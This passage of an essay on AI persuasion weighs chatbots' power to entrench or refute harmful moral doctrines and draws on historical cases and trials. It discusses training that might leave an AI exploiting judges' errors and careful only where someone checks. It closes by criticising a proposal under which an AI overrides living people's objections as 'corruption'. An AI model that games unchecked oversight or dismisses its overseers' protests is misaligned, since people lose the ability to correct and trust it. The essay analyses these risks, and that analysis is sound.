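In the Swedish experiments, explaining a reversed answer helped people hold on to it, so working out a justification with a chatbot could do more than ease guilt. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot working out why they owe their elderly parents nothing might end up believing it more firmly than before, though nobody seems to have tested this over any length of time.

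A private excuse can't coordinate officials as a public argument can. Officials could rely on *Buck v. Bell* because their colleagues knew of it too, but a doctor whose only support is a conversation with a chatbot has no such protection. AI's arguments could coordinate officials only if AI wrote something many of them would know of, such as a court's opinion or a briefing for a whole ministry.

### Would cheaper refutations help?

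AI also makes arguments easier to check, at least on the facts. The American Statistical Association's committee compared the census's figures for every town and county by hand, which a computer could now do in seconds. Wilson Wallis took nine years to publish the simple division that refuted Davenport's claim about Jamaicans, and a reader with a chatbot might have asked for it the same day.

For most of the doctrines in this history, however, finding the mistake took much less time than discrediting the doctrine. For the eight long-lived doctrines other than natural slavery, from Hume's racial hierarchy to Trotsky's defence of terror, the delays before the first sound reply add up to about 66 years, and the delays from that reply to the doctrine's loss of standing add up to about 465. If AI had refuted each doctrine on the day it appeared and nothing else had changed, their combined lifespan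 would have been only an eighth shorter. These doctrines survived refutation, so they make refutation look weaker than it usually is, but they are also the ones that did the most harm.

Chatbots might shorten the second delay too, because they can answer each believer separately. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is a larger reduction than even their own openly persuasive conversation achieved. Landes and colleagues describe one experiment in which belief fell by about 20 per cent and had not recovered two months later.

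Jarvis had a similar success when he explained the census errors to Boudin in person. A chatbot could do the same for every reader of the *Southern Literary Messenger*, which Jarvis could not. But Boudin, unlike Calhoun, had nothing to lose by admitting the mistake. The conspiracy experiments therefore offer hope mainly for correcting people who hold a false belief but don't depend on it.

Stafford is more hopeful. If chatbots persuade mainly by citing evidence, people whose case fits the facts should have the advantage in the long run, and chatbots that lie should lose their audience. He observes that books could always be full of lies, and people still learned to use them. During an election, voters will also hear from the other side.

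This is a good answer to someone like Duranty, whose claim that nobody was starving was simple and false, but a weaker one to Fitzhugh, whose evidence about British mines was mostly true. A chatbot that writes almost 300 words a reply can list true facts for one side faster than a reader can think of what it has left out. More evidence also would not have settled whether Harper's principle, that superior beings should control inferior ones, was right.

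Stafford's other reason for hope is that dishonest chatbots will lose people's trust. But people must first find out that a chatbot has misled them, which can take generations on moral questions. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, people followed advice from a chatbot that had talked nonsense to them minutes earlier.

### Possible safeguards

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how AI might distort a society's judgement, recommends making AI more truthful and less manipulative. It puts the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended, which would still justify some effort. Truthful AI would not have repeated Calhoun's census figures once someone had corrected them, but it could still have argued for Harper's principle.

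McKenna also sees a political difficulty. Under a rule that AI may persuade people only of true things, somebody must decide what is true. If a health service uses AI to promote a new vaccine, people who distrust the vaccine will say the campaign breaks the rule.

Dickens has suggested training AI on questions that have provable answers and penalising the system whenever a human judge approves a provably wrong one. A system that learned not to exploit judges' mistakes in mathematics might then stop exploiting them in ethics. Dickens thinks this probably wouldn't work and might make things worse. One risk is that the system would learn to be careful only where somebody can check. Dickens had also considered having AI write moral arguments as formal proofs, but that suits only some questions. A defender of slavery could write a valid proof by starting from a bad enough premise, because a proof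 shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises.

Coached debaters tied with slowed-down AI, which suggests a cruder measure: limiting the length and speed of chatbots' replies on contested questions. This would remove much of their advantage over people, but it would slow their refutations just as much. Velez and colleagues note that open persuasion, the kind that worked in their experiment, is also easier to regulate. Neither measure would do much about a user who asks a chatbot for an excuse.

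McKenna points out that a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong, or that it is fine, depending on what someone asks. Readers who find one of its arguments convincing can protect themselves a little by asking for the best case against it, and then for a case for a claim they are sure is false. If the case for the false claim is just as convincing, the first argument deserves much less weight. This test estimates how often false conclusions get good arguments, the figure that rose from 30 to 85 per cent in the example. It fails if the company has trained its chatbot to argue one side badly.

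Moral feeling is a much older safeguard. Dai had described moral reflection as a safety mechanism that people already have and that AI might strengthen. Vladimir Slepnev replied that he saw reflection as the danger and instinct as the check on it. People may accept a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, even though they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Lukács's second essay fits this description closely, because its theory removed the scruple he had expressed in his first.

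Dai answered that instinct is reliable only in familiar situations. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Instinct gives little guidance here, and leaving the game running is not automatically the safe choice, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other.

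The historical record supports Slepnev's view when a cruelty is new and Dai's when people are already used to it. Horror at killing patients was a good reason to distrust Binding before anyone had found the mistake in his argument. But a Virginian who had grown up among slaves might feel no horror at slavery. Instinct is therefore more useful for refusing to act on an argument for hurting people than for judging whether existing practices are acceptable. It can also fail when an argument leads people to distrust it. Himmler taught his generals that overcoming pity was a sign of strength, and a chatbot could make the same argument in more polite language.

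Dai's own, more ambitious proposal was for an AI system to take its ultimate goals from idealised people, for example simulated humans living in safe surroundings where nobody could manipulate them. Doing this directly would take too much computing power, so at first the system would learn from real people. If bad arguments later corrupted the real people, the system could set aside what they said and work out what the idealised people would have wanted. One critic objected that people living through a situation may judge it better than idealised people considering it from a distance. Another replied that the idealised people could choose to have the same experiences first.

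Even so, the proposal would let a powerful system treat the objections of living people as symptoms of corruption, much as Cartwright called running away a disease. If the system was wrong, their protests would look the same to it as they would if it were rescuing them from a mistake, and it would have a reason to ignore them.
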